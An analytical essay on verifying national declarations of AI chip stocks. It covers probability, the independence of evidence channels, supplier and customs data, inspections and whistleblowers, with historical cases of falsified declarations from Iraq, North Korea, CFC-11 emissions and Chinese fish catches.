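Friedrich Spee, a German priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches, described the same trap in 1631. Accusers treated a woman's bad life as proof of guilt, but they treated a good life the same way, since witches were said to try to appear virtuous. In *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky explains why this breaks the rules of probability. The probability of guilt before an observation must equal the average probability after it, weighted by how likely each result is, so if one result would raise suspicion, the opposite result must lower it.

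The chip model follows this rule, so agreement and disagreement never both count against the state. The first controlled channel lowers the chance of a violation from 10% to 5% if it agrees and raises it to 39% if it disagrees. Agreement is much more likely, so the weighted average is still 10%. After three agreements the effect reverses. A fourth agreement would raise the chance of a violation from 3.9% to 4.0%, and a disagreement would lower it to 2.6%.

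The objection is still partly right. An honest state can't get far below the floor by producing more of its own records, however good they are. It needs evidence from a channel it doesn't control.

Suppose that after the three agreements, the inspector consults a channel the state does not control. This channel agrees 90% of the time if the state is honest and 20% of the time if the state cheats, whether or not the state has falsified its other records. If the channel agrees, the chance of a violation falls from 3.9% to 0.9%, and a second such agreement would reduce it to 0.2%. Seven more agreements from controlled channels would instead have raised it from 3.9% to 5.4%. If the uncontrolled channel disagreed, the chance would rise to 24%.

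A source that the party doesn't control may still add little evidence. A satellite image that looked right 90% of the time for an honest state and 85% of the time for a cheating one would only reduce the 3.9% to 3.6%. Philosophers have found other exceptions to the idea that varied evidence is always stronger. Claveau (2013) showed that the idea holds up better when unreliable sources are systematically biased than when they answer at random, but that more independence still doesn't always mean stronger confirmation. Claveau and Grenier later called the idea, at best, an "exception-prone rule of thumb".

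Outside evidence also leaves some doubt in practice. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, judges that a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide, but that nobody could fully rule out a hidden one. It counts 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced as traceable to the companies that own them, and expects further tracing to leave about a million unaccounted for. That million is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit is useful, but it is far above the amounts that would matter under MIRI's draft treaty, and it is only as reliable as the production figures used to calculate it.

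Suspicion becomes impossible to refute if the inspector can keep extending it, because someone determined to distrust a state can always suggest that it has compromised the outside channel too. If the inspector thinks there is a 50% chance that a falsifying state has done so, agreement from the outside channel reduces the 3.9% only to 2.5%. At 100%, the outside channel is no better than one the state controls. Governments sometimes hold on to mistaken suspicions, as the United States did about Iraq's weapons in 2003.

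As a partial safeguard, the inspector can write down the inputs before the data arrive, including the initial chance of a violation, the chance of falsification and the results that would clear the state. Two governments may still disagree because they start from different chances of a violation. With the same three controlled channels, a government that began at 1% would end at 0.4%, and one that began at 50% would end at 26%. But if they accept the other inputs, both should find that the channels divided the odds of a violation by about 2.8. They can then argue openly about their starting points and about which uncontrolled channel would bring their estimates closest together.

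## What makes a channel independent of the declaring state

A foreign analyst's estimate can rest entirely on the declaring state's figures, while a meter inside the state can be trustworthy if the inspector installed and sealed it. Location alone therefore doesn't make a channel independent. A fully independent channel meets three conditions:

- The declaring state cannot alter the raw data.
- The method that turns the data into a chip count does not borrow the state's figures.
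- Nobody calibrated the method against the state's past disclosures.

The declaring state does not control a channel that meets only the raw-data condition, but such a channel can still reproduce the state's own number. The table gives examples of channels that meet some conditions and fail others.

| Channel | State can't alter the data | Borrows no figures | Not calibrated on past disclosures |
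|---|---|---|---|
| The state's electricity records, with power per chip measured abroad | No | Yes | Yes |
| Satellite images, with the state's current figure for power per chip | Yes | No | Yes |
| Satellite images, with a ratio worked out from an old declaration | Yes | Yes | No |
| A foreign factory's production records, with its own test results | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Calibration is the easiest problem to overlook. Suppose a state holds 500,000 chips but declares 400,000. An analyst estimates from satellite images that its AI data centres draw 750 megawatts, and divides the declared total by this figure to get 533 chips per megawatt. The true ratio is 667. A year later, the state holds 1,000,000 chips and the analyst correctly measures 1,500 megawatts, but applying the old ratio gives an estimate of only 800,000 chips. If the state declares 800,000, the estimate matches the declaration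 exactly, even though the analyst used nothing from the new declaration.

Inspectors can often fix problems with borrowing and calibration without the state's help. In this case, they could measure power per chip at a data centre in another country that uses the same chip model. But they can't fix raw data that the state has altered. Meeting the three conditions also doesn't make a channel accurate, because two fully independent analysts can still make the same honest mistake about packaging yields.

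### Which measurements the inspector must protect

One independent channel may not be enough, because the state can instead falsify data that the channel doesn't cover. In *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks*, Bi and Zhang (2013) studied power grids in which some measurements are protected, meaning that an attacker can't change their readings. They proved that a set of protected measurements rules out undetectable falsification of certain quantities if, and only if, those measurements alone determine the quantities.

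The proof uses the earlier result that an undetectable change has the form *a* = *Hc*, where *c* is the error the state wants to put into the estimate. The state can't change the protected readings, so *c* must not affect them. If the protected readings determine the chip stock, any error in the stock would change at least one of them, so *c* can't include such an error. If they don't determine the stock, at least two chip stocks fit the same protected readings, so the state can report a false one and adjust the unprotected channels to match.

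In the earlier stock example, a state with 1,000,000 chips declared 800,000 by hiding 200,000 from its production figure. Suppose a foreign factory now makes all the logic dies, and its records force the state to report production correctly. The state can instead declare 240,000 retirements when only 40,000 chips were retired:

600,000 + 450,000 + 50,000 − 60,000 − 240,000 = 800,000

A state can report production truthfully and still hide chips by falsifying another figure, such as retirements, so that the books balance. To rule this out, the inspector needs either a protected count of the closing stock or protected figures for all five terms used to calculate it. Protecting the production figure alone still helps, because it leaves the state fewer figures to falsify. An inspector can then concentrate on retirements and ask to see the scrapped chips.

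Defending every quantity in a power grid takes at least as many protected measurements as there are unknowns, which can mean several hundred, so Bi and Zhang looked for the cheapest way to defend only the most important quantities. A chip inspector's problem is easier because the main quantity to defend is the closing stock. Bi and Zhang also list guards, video monitoring and tamper-proof communication as ways to protect a meter, so an inspector can create protected channels as well as look for existing ones.

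The theorem does not account for measurement error. When channels are noisy, a falsification that must leave a trace under the theorem may still be too small to notice.

### Foreign suppliers' records

A foundry knows how many wafers it processed for each customer, and a memory maker knows how many stacks it sold. These counts should be close to exact, because the companies use them to bill customers. Most of the error comes from converting them into an estimate of finished chips, which requires an assumption about packaging yields.

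Makers of chipmaking equipment know how many machines they delivered, which indicates a factory's capacity but not its output. If an inspector knew only that a factory ran at between half and full capacity, the highest possible output would be twice the lowest. Machines for advanced packaging are a better guide to AI chip capacity than machines for making logic wafers, because most advanced logic wafers go into other products.

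A state can avoid foreign suppliers by building up its own. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, lists Huawei chips made by both TSMC and China's SMIC among China's sources of AI computing power. TSMC's records would cover only the chips TSMC made. Sales records for the memory that Chinese firms stockpiled would also be limited, showing roughly how many chips Huawei could make but not how many it had made by a given date.

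Suppliers can be mistaken about who is buying, and a government can pressure a supplier that depends on its market. Even so, supplier records have worked well in arms control. In Iraq, for example, UN inspectors used them to challenge official declarations.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a rule that requires chip factories to send quarterly reports on certain customers to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces US export controls. American inspectors could use these reports to check China's declared chip count, but Chinese inspectors checking the US count would want the data directly from the factories, because the US government could alter its copy.

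### The trading partner's customs data

An international shipment should appear in the customs records of both the exporting and importing countries, so an inspector can compare the declaring state's imports with its trading partners' exports. Customs data can also show where chips went when company accounts don't. TrendForce (2025) notes that Nvidia reports revenue by billing location and doesn't have to disclose where its chips physically go. Malaysia's chip imports in one quarter of 2025 equaled about an eighth of Nvidia's projected revenue. In October 2026, Epoch AI launched a data explorer that uses customs records to estimate national shares of AI chip imports.

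Two countries' records of the same trade can disagree badly. Epoch AI's Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. In the largest case in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, $2.5 billion bought about 141,000 H100-equivalents. At that price, the $3.2 billion gap between the two records would be roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents if it consisted entirely of AI servers.

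Some of the gap could be innocent. Import values usually include freight and insurance, while export values usually don't, and a shipment that leaves in December may arrive in January, but these differences are far too small to explain a sixfold gap. More of it could come from goods that only pass through Malaysia and aren't counted as Malaysian exports, or from the two customs services filing the same machine under different headings. Some headings are also very broad. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, a category that is not limited to AI servers. An inspector would need records of individual shipments to separate these explanations from smuggling.

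Smuggling is also plausible, because Malaysian customs has caught traders lying on their forms. In June 2026, it seized 72 servers worth about S$16.7 million at Kuala Lumpur airport. The paperwork listed them as "computer components" and Malaysia as a transit stop, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes a later seizure of servers declared as electric components. If these shipments had got through, Malaysia would not have recorded them as server exports.

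If China is the declaring state, Malaysia's record is the one China doesn't control, but it gave a much lower figure. An inspector who trusted it and ignored China's would have missed most of the imports. Malaysia's figure was probably lower because traders had more to fear there, since Malaysia introduced permits for US-made AI chips in 2025. In China, according to Epoch AI, selling export-controlled chips is legal, so importers had less reason to lie. A treaty that limited China's chips could reverse these incentives, and China's figure might then be too low.

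A trader can therefore corrupt a foreign customs record without bribing anyone. If the trader works for the declaring state, the state effectively controls part of its partner's data. Investigators can look for such cases by tracing individual shipments, but this finds relatively little. The 50 shipments that C4ADS traced through Vietnam, India and Malaysia were worth about $13.4 million, or 0.4% as much as the Malaysian gap.

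### Satellite images and power

Satellite images show buildings, cooling equipment and power connections. Analysts use these to estimate how much electricity a site can supply, and then how many chips it could run. Epoch AI's range for Amazon's Trainium2 chips, 1.3 million to 2.7 million, gives an idea of the error. If that was a 90% interval, the standard error was about 22%, even though Epoch AI already knew which sites to look at.

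Unknown sites make the total too low. Federal Reserve staff (2026) included only verified systems from Epoch AI's data on Chinese AI clusters and warned readers to treat the figures as lower bounds. The total can also be too high, because a company may finish a building long before its chips arrive.

A state can't edit a foreign satellite's images, but it can decide what is visible from above. It can also falsify the electricity records of its own power companies. Heat measurements from space or meters that the inspector installs would be harder to falsify, though the inspector would still need an independent figure for power per chip to estimate the number of chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the think tank RAND, describes satellite images as a useful but less robust supplement to other methods.

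### Serial numbers and inspections

Each AI chip has a serial number, so an inspector can in principle follow it from the factory to a data centre. Avellar and Grunewald suggest tracing a random sample of chips through contracts, shipping papers and delivery records. They rate this method's effectiveness as low, because people can forge documents and companies can hide behind complicated ownership.

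Avellar and Grunewald rate physical inspection much higher, but it depends on a reliable list of the chips that should be at the site. BIS's licence and export records show how many chips a company has shipped to a customer over time, not how many are at a site today. Inspections can fail even with a good list. In a 2026 case involving people linked to the server maker Super Micro, US prosecutors alleged that the defendants used fake equipment to deceive inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that machines work and, ideally, verifying each sampled chip's identity with a cryptographic key.

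The inspector could also ask owners to send in chips. Under Avellar and Grunewald's proposal, BIS would choose serial numbers at random, and the owners would have 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or similar office. This shouldn't disrupt a data centre much, because operators already replace faulty chips, at a rate of about 0.45% a year in one group of 1,056 Nvidia chips. If 5% of the chips on a list were missing, 59 random requests would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

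However, this only tests chips that are on the list. A state that declares 800,000 chips and hides another 200,000 can produce any of the declared ones, so it would pass every request. If the list instead came from a foreign factory and contained all 1,000,000 serial numbers, the state would have to explain what had happened to the other 200,000 chips, and the inspector could ask for proof that a sample of them had left the country or been destroyed.

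A server at a known place can also check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply, which limits how far away the chip can be. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. The method can't track chips in storage or in transit, and someone who controlled the servers could fake the results. Nvidia is developing a version that uses Nvidia's own servers, so a Chinese inspector checking the United States would have to treat it as a channel under US control.

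### Whistleblowers

Whistleblowers can reveal a hidden site that doesn't appear in any record. They are more likely to know that something is wrong than to know the total number of chips, so inspectors should normally treat their reports as a reason to visit a site, not as a count of chips.

The chance of a report depends on how many people know. If each insider independently has a 1% chance of coming forward in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 87% with 200 insiders and 18% with 20. In reality, their decisions are related, because a state can choose loyal staff or threaten all of them at once. Inspectors therefore can't conclude much from silence. The declaring state or one of its rivals might also plant a false report.

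Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think such programmes are likely to be effective and note that they have a strong precedent. Baker and colleagues agree about the precedent but think it is unclear how effective the programmes would be, because that depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are.

### Two smuggling estimates that share evidence

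Many estimates are only partly independent of one another. Epoch AI's smuggling study, for example, estimates the same quantity in two ways, from chips leaving the legal supply chain and from chips reaching buyers in China. A smuggled chip has to do both, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

The diversion estimate starts with indictments and press investigations, which allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI then adjusts this total for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Its central assumption is that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, but considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells, then adds an allowance for chips that don't go through sellers.

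| Estimate | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | about 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale | about 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | about 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The medians are fairly close, but this is weak confirmation because both intervals are so wide. Even if the two estimates were completely independent, they could easily differ by a factor of four.

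They also share some evidence. Five cases appear on both sides, but they account for only about 9,000 H100-equivalents, or 3% of the alleged diversion. The overlap could be larger. The *Financial Times* reported that sellers moved over $1 billion of chips into China during a few months of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 44,000 H100-equivalents. Some of those chips may have come from the Super Micro case, which makes up half of the alleged diversion, but Epoch AI couldn't tell how many.

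Megaspeed's disputed chips make up another 40% of the alleged diversion, so two cases account for nearly all of it. Epoch AI allows that Megaspeed may have diverted none.

Epoch AI took its 2024 range for the number of sellers, and most of its range for their sales, from an earlier model by CNAS. ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, also started from the CNAS model when it estimated that 452,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled, so its estimate is not a fully independent check on Epoch AI's.

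The Chinese government can't change a US indictment, but it could make it much harder for journalists to interview sellers in China. That would weaken the resale estimate more than the diversion estimate. Epoch AI averages the two estimates, which narrows the interval. The narrower interval is justified only to the extent that the estimates' errors are independent.

### Testing one uncontrolled channel

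Suppose an inspector finds a channel that meets all three conditions but isn't very precise. In the earlier example, the state held 1,000,000 chips and declared 800,000. It had falsified three channels so that they averaged 800,000, with a standard error of about 69,000. The new channel gives an estimate of 1,000,000 with a standard error of 200,000, which is about as precise as the satellite estimate for Amazon.

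The usual way to combine estimates is to weight each one by its precision, which is 1 divided by the square of its standard error. The new channel then gets only about 11% of the weight, and the combined estimate is

0.893 × 800,000 + 0.107 × 1,000,000 ≈ 821,000

The standard error of this estimate is about 65,000, so the 95% interval runs from 693,000 to 950,000. The interval excludes the true stock, even though the one honest channel was exactly right. The chi-squared test doesn't reveal the error either, because its total for the four channels is 1.8, far below the 5% threshold of 7.8.

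The inspector should instead compare the new channel directly with the declaration. The gap is 200,000 chips, or one standard error. Even if the declaration were accurate, random error would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 16% of the time, so the gap alone wouldn't justify an accusation. But the outside evidence still fits a stock of 1,000,000 better than one of 800,000, which is not visible in the combined estimate.

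The table shows how often each approach would detect 200,000 hidden chips if the inspector accepted a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Standard error of the uncontrolled channel | Compared directly with the declaration | Combined with the falsified channels first |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 26% | 9% |
| 120,000 | 51% | 21% |
| 80,000 | 80% | 50% |
| 40,000 | over 99% | over 99% |

The direct test needs a standard error of about 80,000 to detect the falsification 80% of the time. The gap must be 1.645 standard errors to reach the alarm threshold, plus another 0.84 to trigger the alarm 80% of the time, for a total of about 2.49. Dividing 200,000 by 2.49 gives about 80,000. With a standard error of 200,000, the state would have to hide almost 500,000 chips for the inspector to have the same 80% chance of detecting it.

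The inspector should test a channel the state does not control against the declaration before averaging it with channels the state does control. The weights in that average are valid only if no channel has been falsified, which the inspector is still trying to establish. If none has been, combining the channels first is the best approach because it uses all the data. If the test is weak, the inspector should report the estimate from the uncontrolled channel separately, even when the test finds no discrepancy.

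When an inspector has several channels that the declaring state doesn't control, it makes sense to average them with one another and test the result, because testing five of them separately would produce at least one false alarm 23% of the time. Seven independent channels, each with a standard error of 200,000, would together reach the required precision. But if their errors had a correlation of just 0.2, the combined error would stay above about 89,000 however many channels the inspector added.

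### Whether six layers are really independent

Baker and colleagues propose six layers for verifying rules on how states use AI chips, and call them "largely independent". They think a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself. The layers share some important dependencies.

| Layer | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Security features built into AI chips | Trustworthy chip suppliers |
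| Devices that monitor data passing between chips | Vetted devices and trusted computers to analyse the data |
| Sensors, such as power meters | Secure sensors and trusted computers to analyse the data |
| Whistleblower programmes | The number and loyalty of accomplices |
| Interviews with staff | Whether accomplices can lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Access to people, computers and communications |

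The two layers that use external devices both need trusted computers for analysis, so a state that compromised those computers could weaken both layers. Whistleblowing and interviews depend on many of the same people, so a small and loyal team could defeat both. Intelligence agencies also recruit human sources, but they can intercept communications and break into computers too, which makes intelligence gathering more separate from whistleblowing and interviews.

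Correlated failures between layers could greatly weaken detection. Suppose each layer misses a violation 30% of the time. Six independent layers would all miss it only 0.07% of the time. If the layers instead formed three pairs that always failed together, they would all miss it 2.7% of the time, or 37 times as often. Real layers would probably fall between these extremes. The claim of independence is most convincing for layers of different kinds, since workforce loyalty, for example, doesn't help a state break a chip's cryptography.

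Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the technical layers will probably be circumventable until much more research is done. The layers based on people could start sooner, so an agreement signed in the near future would rely most heavily on those layers, which all share the same workforce.

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips through the supply chain to searching for secret data centres, because secret sites may be hard to find and many small sites can increasingly work together on one training run. Chips also come from a small number of factories, which makes production easier to watch. Scher and Thiergart would monitor data centres too, but they expect tracking chips to be more reliable.

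In this approach, inspectors locate the chips once and then keep them under observation, using cameras or security features on the chips. The starting list can be independent of both the United States and China if inspectors compile it by monitoring factories in third states. If they begin with each state's own report, any chips left out of it can remain uncounted, however good the cameras are.

Factory monitoring also can't show how many chips a state had before monitoring began. At the recent growth rate, those older chips would fall to about 16% of the total within two years. But if the agreement stopped production, they would remain almost the whole stock, and inspectors would need old supplier records or physical searches to check them.

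The two proposals work best together. Devices attached to known chips can't establish on their own how many chips exist, but supply-chain tracking can. Baker and colleagues' layers can then help show what those chips are doing, and whistleblowers or intelligence agencies may find chips missing from the original list.

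## Past declarations tested against outside data

Outside data have contradicted official figures in several well-documented cases, including Iraq's weapons declarations, North Korea's account of its plutonium, the reported production of the banned gas CFC-11, and China's reported fish catches. Iraq is also the best-known case in which outsiders wrongly treated missing material as proof of hidden weapons.

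### Iraq's missiles and growth medium

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare and give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. A UN commission, UNSCOM, checked the declarations. Iraq's missile account covered 819 Scud missiles imported from the Soviet Union. Iraq also declared that it had never had an offensive biological weapons programme, only a small research project with ten staff.

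Iraqi ministries and weapons agencies held nearly all the records, and Iraq said it had destroyed many of those records. UNSCOM's *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (April 1995) called parts of the missile account "confusing, misleading or inaccurate". Inspectors therefore asked the governments of Iraq's former suppliers for information. The replies mostly supported Iraq's later declarations. Some governments still hadn't answered four years into the inspections.

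Suppliers knew what Iraq had bought but not what it had built. According to UNSCOM's *Tenth report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (1995), inspectors drew up the original account of the 819 missiles before they knew that Iraq had made and tested similar missiles. Iraq had also declared that it secretly destroyed 89 missiles in 1991, but a second UNSCOM report, from October 1995, put the number at 83. Iraq seems to have invented the other six to hide undeclared tests and its efforts to build its own missiles. Like the 200,000 false retirements in the earlier chip example, they made the declared totals add up.

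Iraq's imports of growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria, did most to undermine its biological declaration. Iraq said its hospitals used less than 200 kg a year, but UNSCOM found that it had imported nearly 39,000 kg in 1988 alone. At the declared rate, that would have lasted about 195 years, but the manufacturer guaranteed the product for only four or five. It came in drums of 25 to 100 kg, although hospitals normally need packages of 1 kg or less because the medium spoils quickly once opened.

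Inspectors found about 22 tonnes still in storage, which left 17 tonnes missing. Iraq claimed it had sent the missing medium to hospitals and that rioters had destroyed it there after the war. Iraq later admitted it had "recreated" the documents it first offered as proof.

*UNSCOM and the Iraqi Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of UN reports by the Federation of American Scientists, reports that Iraq denied everything when UNSCOM confronted it in February 1995. On 1 July Iraq admitted producing biological agents, but not putting them into weapons. UNSCOM suspected that Iraq had chosen the figures in its new account to explain the missing medium. Once Iraq knew which balance the inspectors were checking, it could adjust its production and consumption figures together, as in the matching changes described earlier.

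Iraq admitted more in August, after General Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. It said it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents, and it directed inspectors to a chicken farm that held over half a million pages of documents.

The documents showed how much the inspectors had missed. In June 1995, UNSCOM's chairman had reported that inspectors had done most of what they needed to on missiles and chemical weapons. The new evidence convinced UNSCOM that Iraq had made the nerve agent VX on an industrial scale, although Iraq had admitted only to laboratory work. According to UNSCOM's *Disarmament* (1999), inspectors had generally reached their earlier positive findings by taking Iraq's declarations at face value.

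### How missing material became presumed weapons

After 1995, outsiders had good reason to be suspicious of any remaining gap in Iraq's declarations. Some gaps shrank. The Project on Defense Alternatives, a US research group, put the growth medium still unverified in 2003 at about 2,160 kg, down from 17 tonnes. But new gaps also appeared. In 1998, inspectors saw an Iraqi document suggesting that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared. If so, every later calculation started from the wrong opening stock.

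UN inspectors left Iraq at the end of 1998, and a successor body, UNMOVIC, began inspections in November 2002. In *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, UNMOVIC's head, Hans Blix, said that an Iraqi document suggested some 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for. He warned against jumping to the conclusion that the agent existed.

UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (March 2003) reported a "strong presumption" that Iraq had not destroyed about 10,000 litres of anthrax, which might still exist. The argument relied partly on growth medium. Making 7,000 undeclared litres would have used about 140 kg of yeast extract, and Iraq said 167 kg had been lost or stolen.

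BASIC (2018), a British-American security think tank, notes that the US and British governments made wide-ranging claims about "unaccounted for" Iraqi biological stockpiles. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies estimated that Iraq had 100 to 500 tonnes of chemical agents. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of an official US review, found that this estimate rested mainly on Iraq's production capacity, its estimated stocks of ingredients and gaps in its accounts.

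After the invasion in March 2003, US-led investigators found no such stockpiles. The only chemical weapons they recovered dated from before the 1991 war. The investigators concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, with no inspectors present to confirm it.

A former member of the biological programme gave investigators from the Iraq Survey Group a plausible explanation for the missing growth medium, saying that about 550 kg declared as lost had gone into making undeclared anthrax before the 1991 war. If that is right, the missing medium was evidence of past production but not of a surviving stock.

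The Iraq Survey Group's *Biological Warfare* reports that even these investigators, who had access to sites, documents and many of the scientists, still did not know how much of each agent Iraq had made, how much it had put into weapons, how many weapons it had filled, or how much bulk agent it had destroyed. They judged that Iraq had probably destroyed its remaining bulk agent in 1991 and 1992. Iraqi staff had disposed of some at Radwaniyah, near Baghdad, but Iraq never declared this, even though inspectors were asking for evidence of destruction.

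An inspector sees only the total gap in a material balance, which can have several causes. Some of the missing material may still exist, people may have used or destroyed it without keeping records, or the earlier figures may have been wrong.

Sources outside Iraq's control added to the mistake. US analysts treated a type of tanker truck as a sign of chemical weapons, and thought they saw more activity involving these trucks from March 2002. The WMD Commission found that the increase may have been partly due to US satellites taking more pictures. Nearly all the information on alleged mobile biological laboratories came from one Iraqi, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. One CIA analyst said that much of the confidence about chemical weapons was based on the confidence about biological ones. Curveball's story therefore inflated both estimates.

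Iraq and UNSCOM also disagreed about who had to prove what. In 1998, Iraq argued that UNSCOM should either show that Iraq still had banned weapons or declare that it had complied. UNSCOM replied that this would make serious errors likely, because Iraq controlled the most important information. UNSCOM had good reason to refuse to certify compliance, but that was not evidence that weapons existed. Blix made this distinction in June 2003, when he said that unexplained gaps did not prove that weapons existed, but that other countries could not be confident the programmes had ended until Iraq explained the gaps (UN News, *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq’s weapons, Blix tells Security Council*, 2003).

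### North Korea's plutonium

In its first declaration to the IAEA, in May 1992, North Korea reported separating about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. North Korea ran the plant and kept all of its records, but IAEA inspectors took their own samples, including smears from equipment that had handled plutonium. IAEA and US laboratories analysed the samples.

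The laboratories could date the plutonium because one form of it, plutonium-241, slowly decays into americium-241. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the amount present later shows how long ago the separation took place. Half of the plutonium-241 decays in about 14.3 years. After *t* years,

americium-241 / remaining plutonium-241 ≈ 2^(*t*/14.3) − 1

The ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 is about 5% one year after the plutonium is separated, 10% after two and 16% after three. Samples from North Korea pointed to at least three separations, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium in the waste also didn't match the plutonium North Korea had declared.

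The samples gave much better information about dates than about quantities. The IAEA could not tell whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms, so in February 1993 it asked to inspect two suspected nuclear waste sites. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it suspended its withdrawal in June. A 1994 agreement with the United States froze the plant but postponed the question of past production.

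### New emissions of a banned gas

CFC-11, a gas once widely used to make insulating foam, damages the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to end production of such gases by 2010. They report their own production, and by 2006 the reported total for CFC-11 was close to zero.

Scientists can check this total without any government's records, because CFC-11 from anywhere mixes through the atmosphere. The gas follows a stock equation much like the one for chips:

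closing amount in the air = opening amount + emissions − natural breakdown

Scientists measure how much CFC-11 is in the atmosphere and know roughly how fast it breaks down, so they can calculate emissions. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) found that the gas's decline had slowed by about half after 2012. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, give or take about 5,000 tonnes.

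Old foam also leaks CFC-11, and changes in air circulation can affect the measurements. Montzka and colleagues considered both but concluded that unreported production was the likely cause. Their data pointed to eastern Asia, but not to a particular country.

In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) traced much of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. They used frequent measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, which pick up air from the Chinese mainland. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with the increase mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for at least 40–60% of the global rise. Many other regions had too few stations to show where the rest came from.

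China stepped up inspections and enforcement. Montzka and colleagues later reported that global CFC-11 emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, returning to roughly their 2008–2012 level.

### China's fish catches

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) compiles world fish catch statistics from national reports, which showed the total rising during the 1990s. China reported the largest catch, using figures that local officials had sent to their superiors.

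In *Systematic distortions in world fisheries catch trends*, Watson and Pauly (2001) compared reported catches with those predicted by a statistical model, which used conditions such as depth and biological productivity in each part of the sea. For 1999, the model predicted a Chinese catch of about 5.5 million tonnes, but China had reported 10.1 million. China's overreporting had hidden a global decline. With its figures corrected, the world catch had fallen by about 360,000 tonnes a year since 1988, instead of rising by about 330,000.

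The FAO began presenting world totals with and without China. China later cut its fishery production figures for 2006 by more than 10% after an agricultural census, a much smaller correction than Watson and Pauly's.

The case of China's reported fish catches is less certain than the other three because the outside figure came from a model, not a direct measurement. Szuwalski, Burgess and colleagues (2017) argued in *High fishery catches through trophic cascades in China* that heavy fishing removes large predators, which lets the smaller fish they eat multiply. An ecosystem model that included this effect could roughly reproduce the reported catches in the East China Sea, so the high figures may have been partly real.

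### States, firms and local officials

False national figures do not always come from the national government.

| Case | Probable source of the false figures | Whom they were probably trying to mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Senior officials in charge of weapons | UN inspectors |
| North Korea | The government | The IAEA |
| CFC-11 | Firms that made or used the gas | Chinese regulators |
| Fish catches | Local officials | Their superiors |

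The evidence for state deception is strongest for Iraq and North Korea. When Iraq was caught, its government blamed Kamel, who had fled, and said he had hidden the programmes without telling its senior leaders. The government had an obvious reason to blame him, and Iraqi officials also told UNSCOM that a "high authority" had ordered weapons sites in 1991 to pack up important documents for the state's security organisations.

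In the CFC-11 case, firms had a commercial motive because the banned gas was cheaper than its substitutes. Air measurements could show roughly where the emissions came from but not whether any official knew about them. China's fishing officials had a different motive, because their careers depended partly on growth in output and the agencies that recorded catches were also responsible for increasing them. When Beijing adopted a zero-growth policy in the late 1990s, the reported catch stopped growing.

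The inflated fish catch figures were probably not falsification under the definition used for chip declarations, because the officials were not trying to mislead an inspector. The figures still caused a large common-mode error. Thousands of officials with the same incentive can bias a national total without any order from the central government.

Incentives can also push figures from the same country in opposite directions. *China's distant-water fisheries in the 21st century* (Pauly, Belhabib and colleagues, 2014) estimated that Chinese ships fishing far from home caught about 4.6 million tonnes a year, while China reported about 368,000 tonnes to the FAO. China had overstated its domestic catch, so an inspector who assumed the same bias here would have corrected the figure in the wrong direction.

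An inspector's next step should depend on who falsified the figure. A government deceived by its own firms may help to find them, and CFC-11 emissions fell soon after the discovery. North Korea, by contrast, refused access. For chips, an inspector could ask the state to investigate a suspicious company and see whether it opens the company's records. Cooperation would not prove the state's innocence, since it could give up one company to protect others, but a refusal would make it harder to blame the false figure on a local fraud.

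### What detected cases cannot show

In all four cases, outsiders could compare the official figures with other evidence. Foreign sellers knew about Iraq's purchases, plutonium and CFC-11 left physical traces, and the biology of the sea put a rough limit on the catch. These cases don't show that large falsifications usually leave such evidence.

The cases can't support that conclusion, because they leave out any falsification that nobody detected. Four detected falsifications could be four out of five, a detection rate of 80%, or four out of 400, a rate of 1%. Adding more detected cases would not help, since the number of undetected ones would still be unknown.

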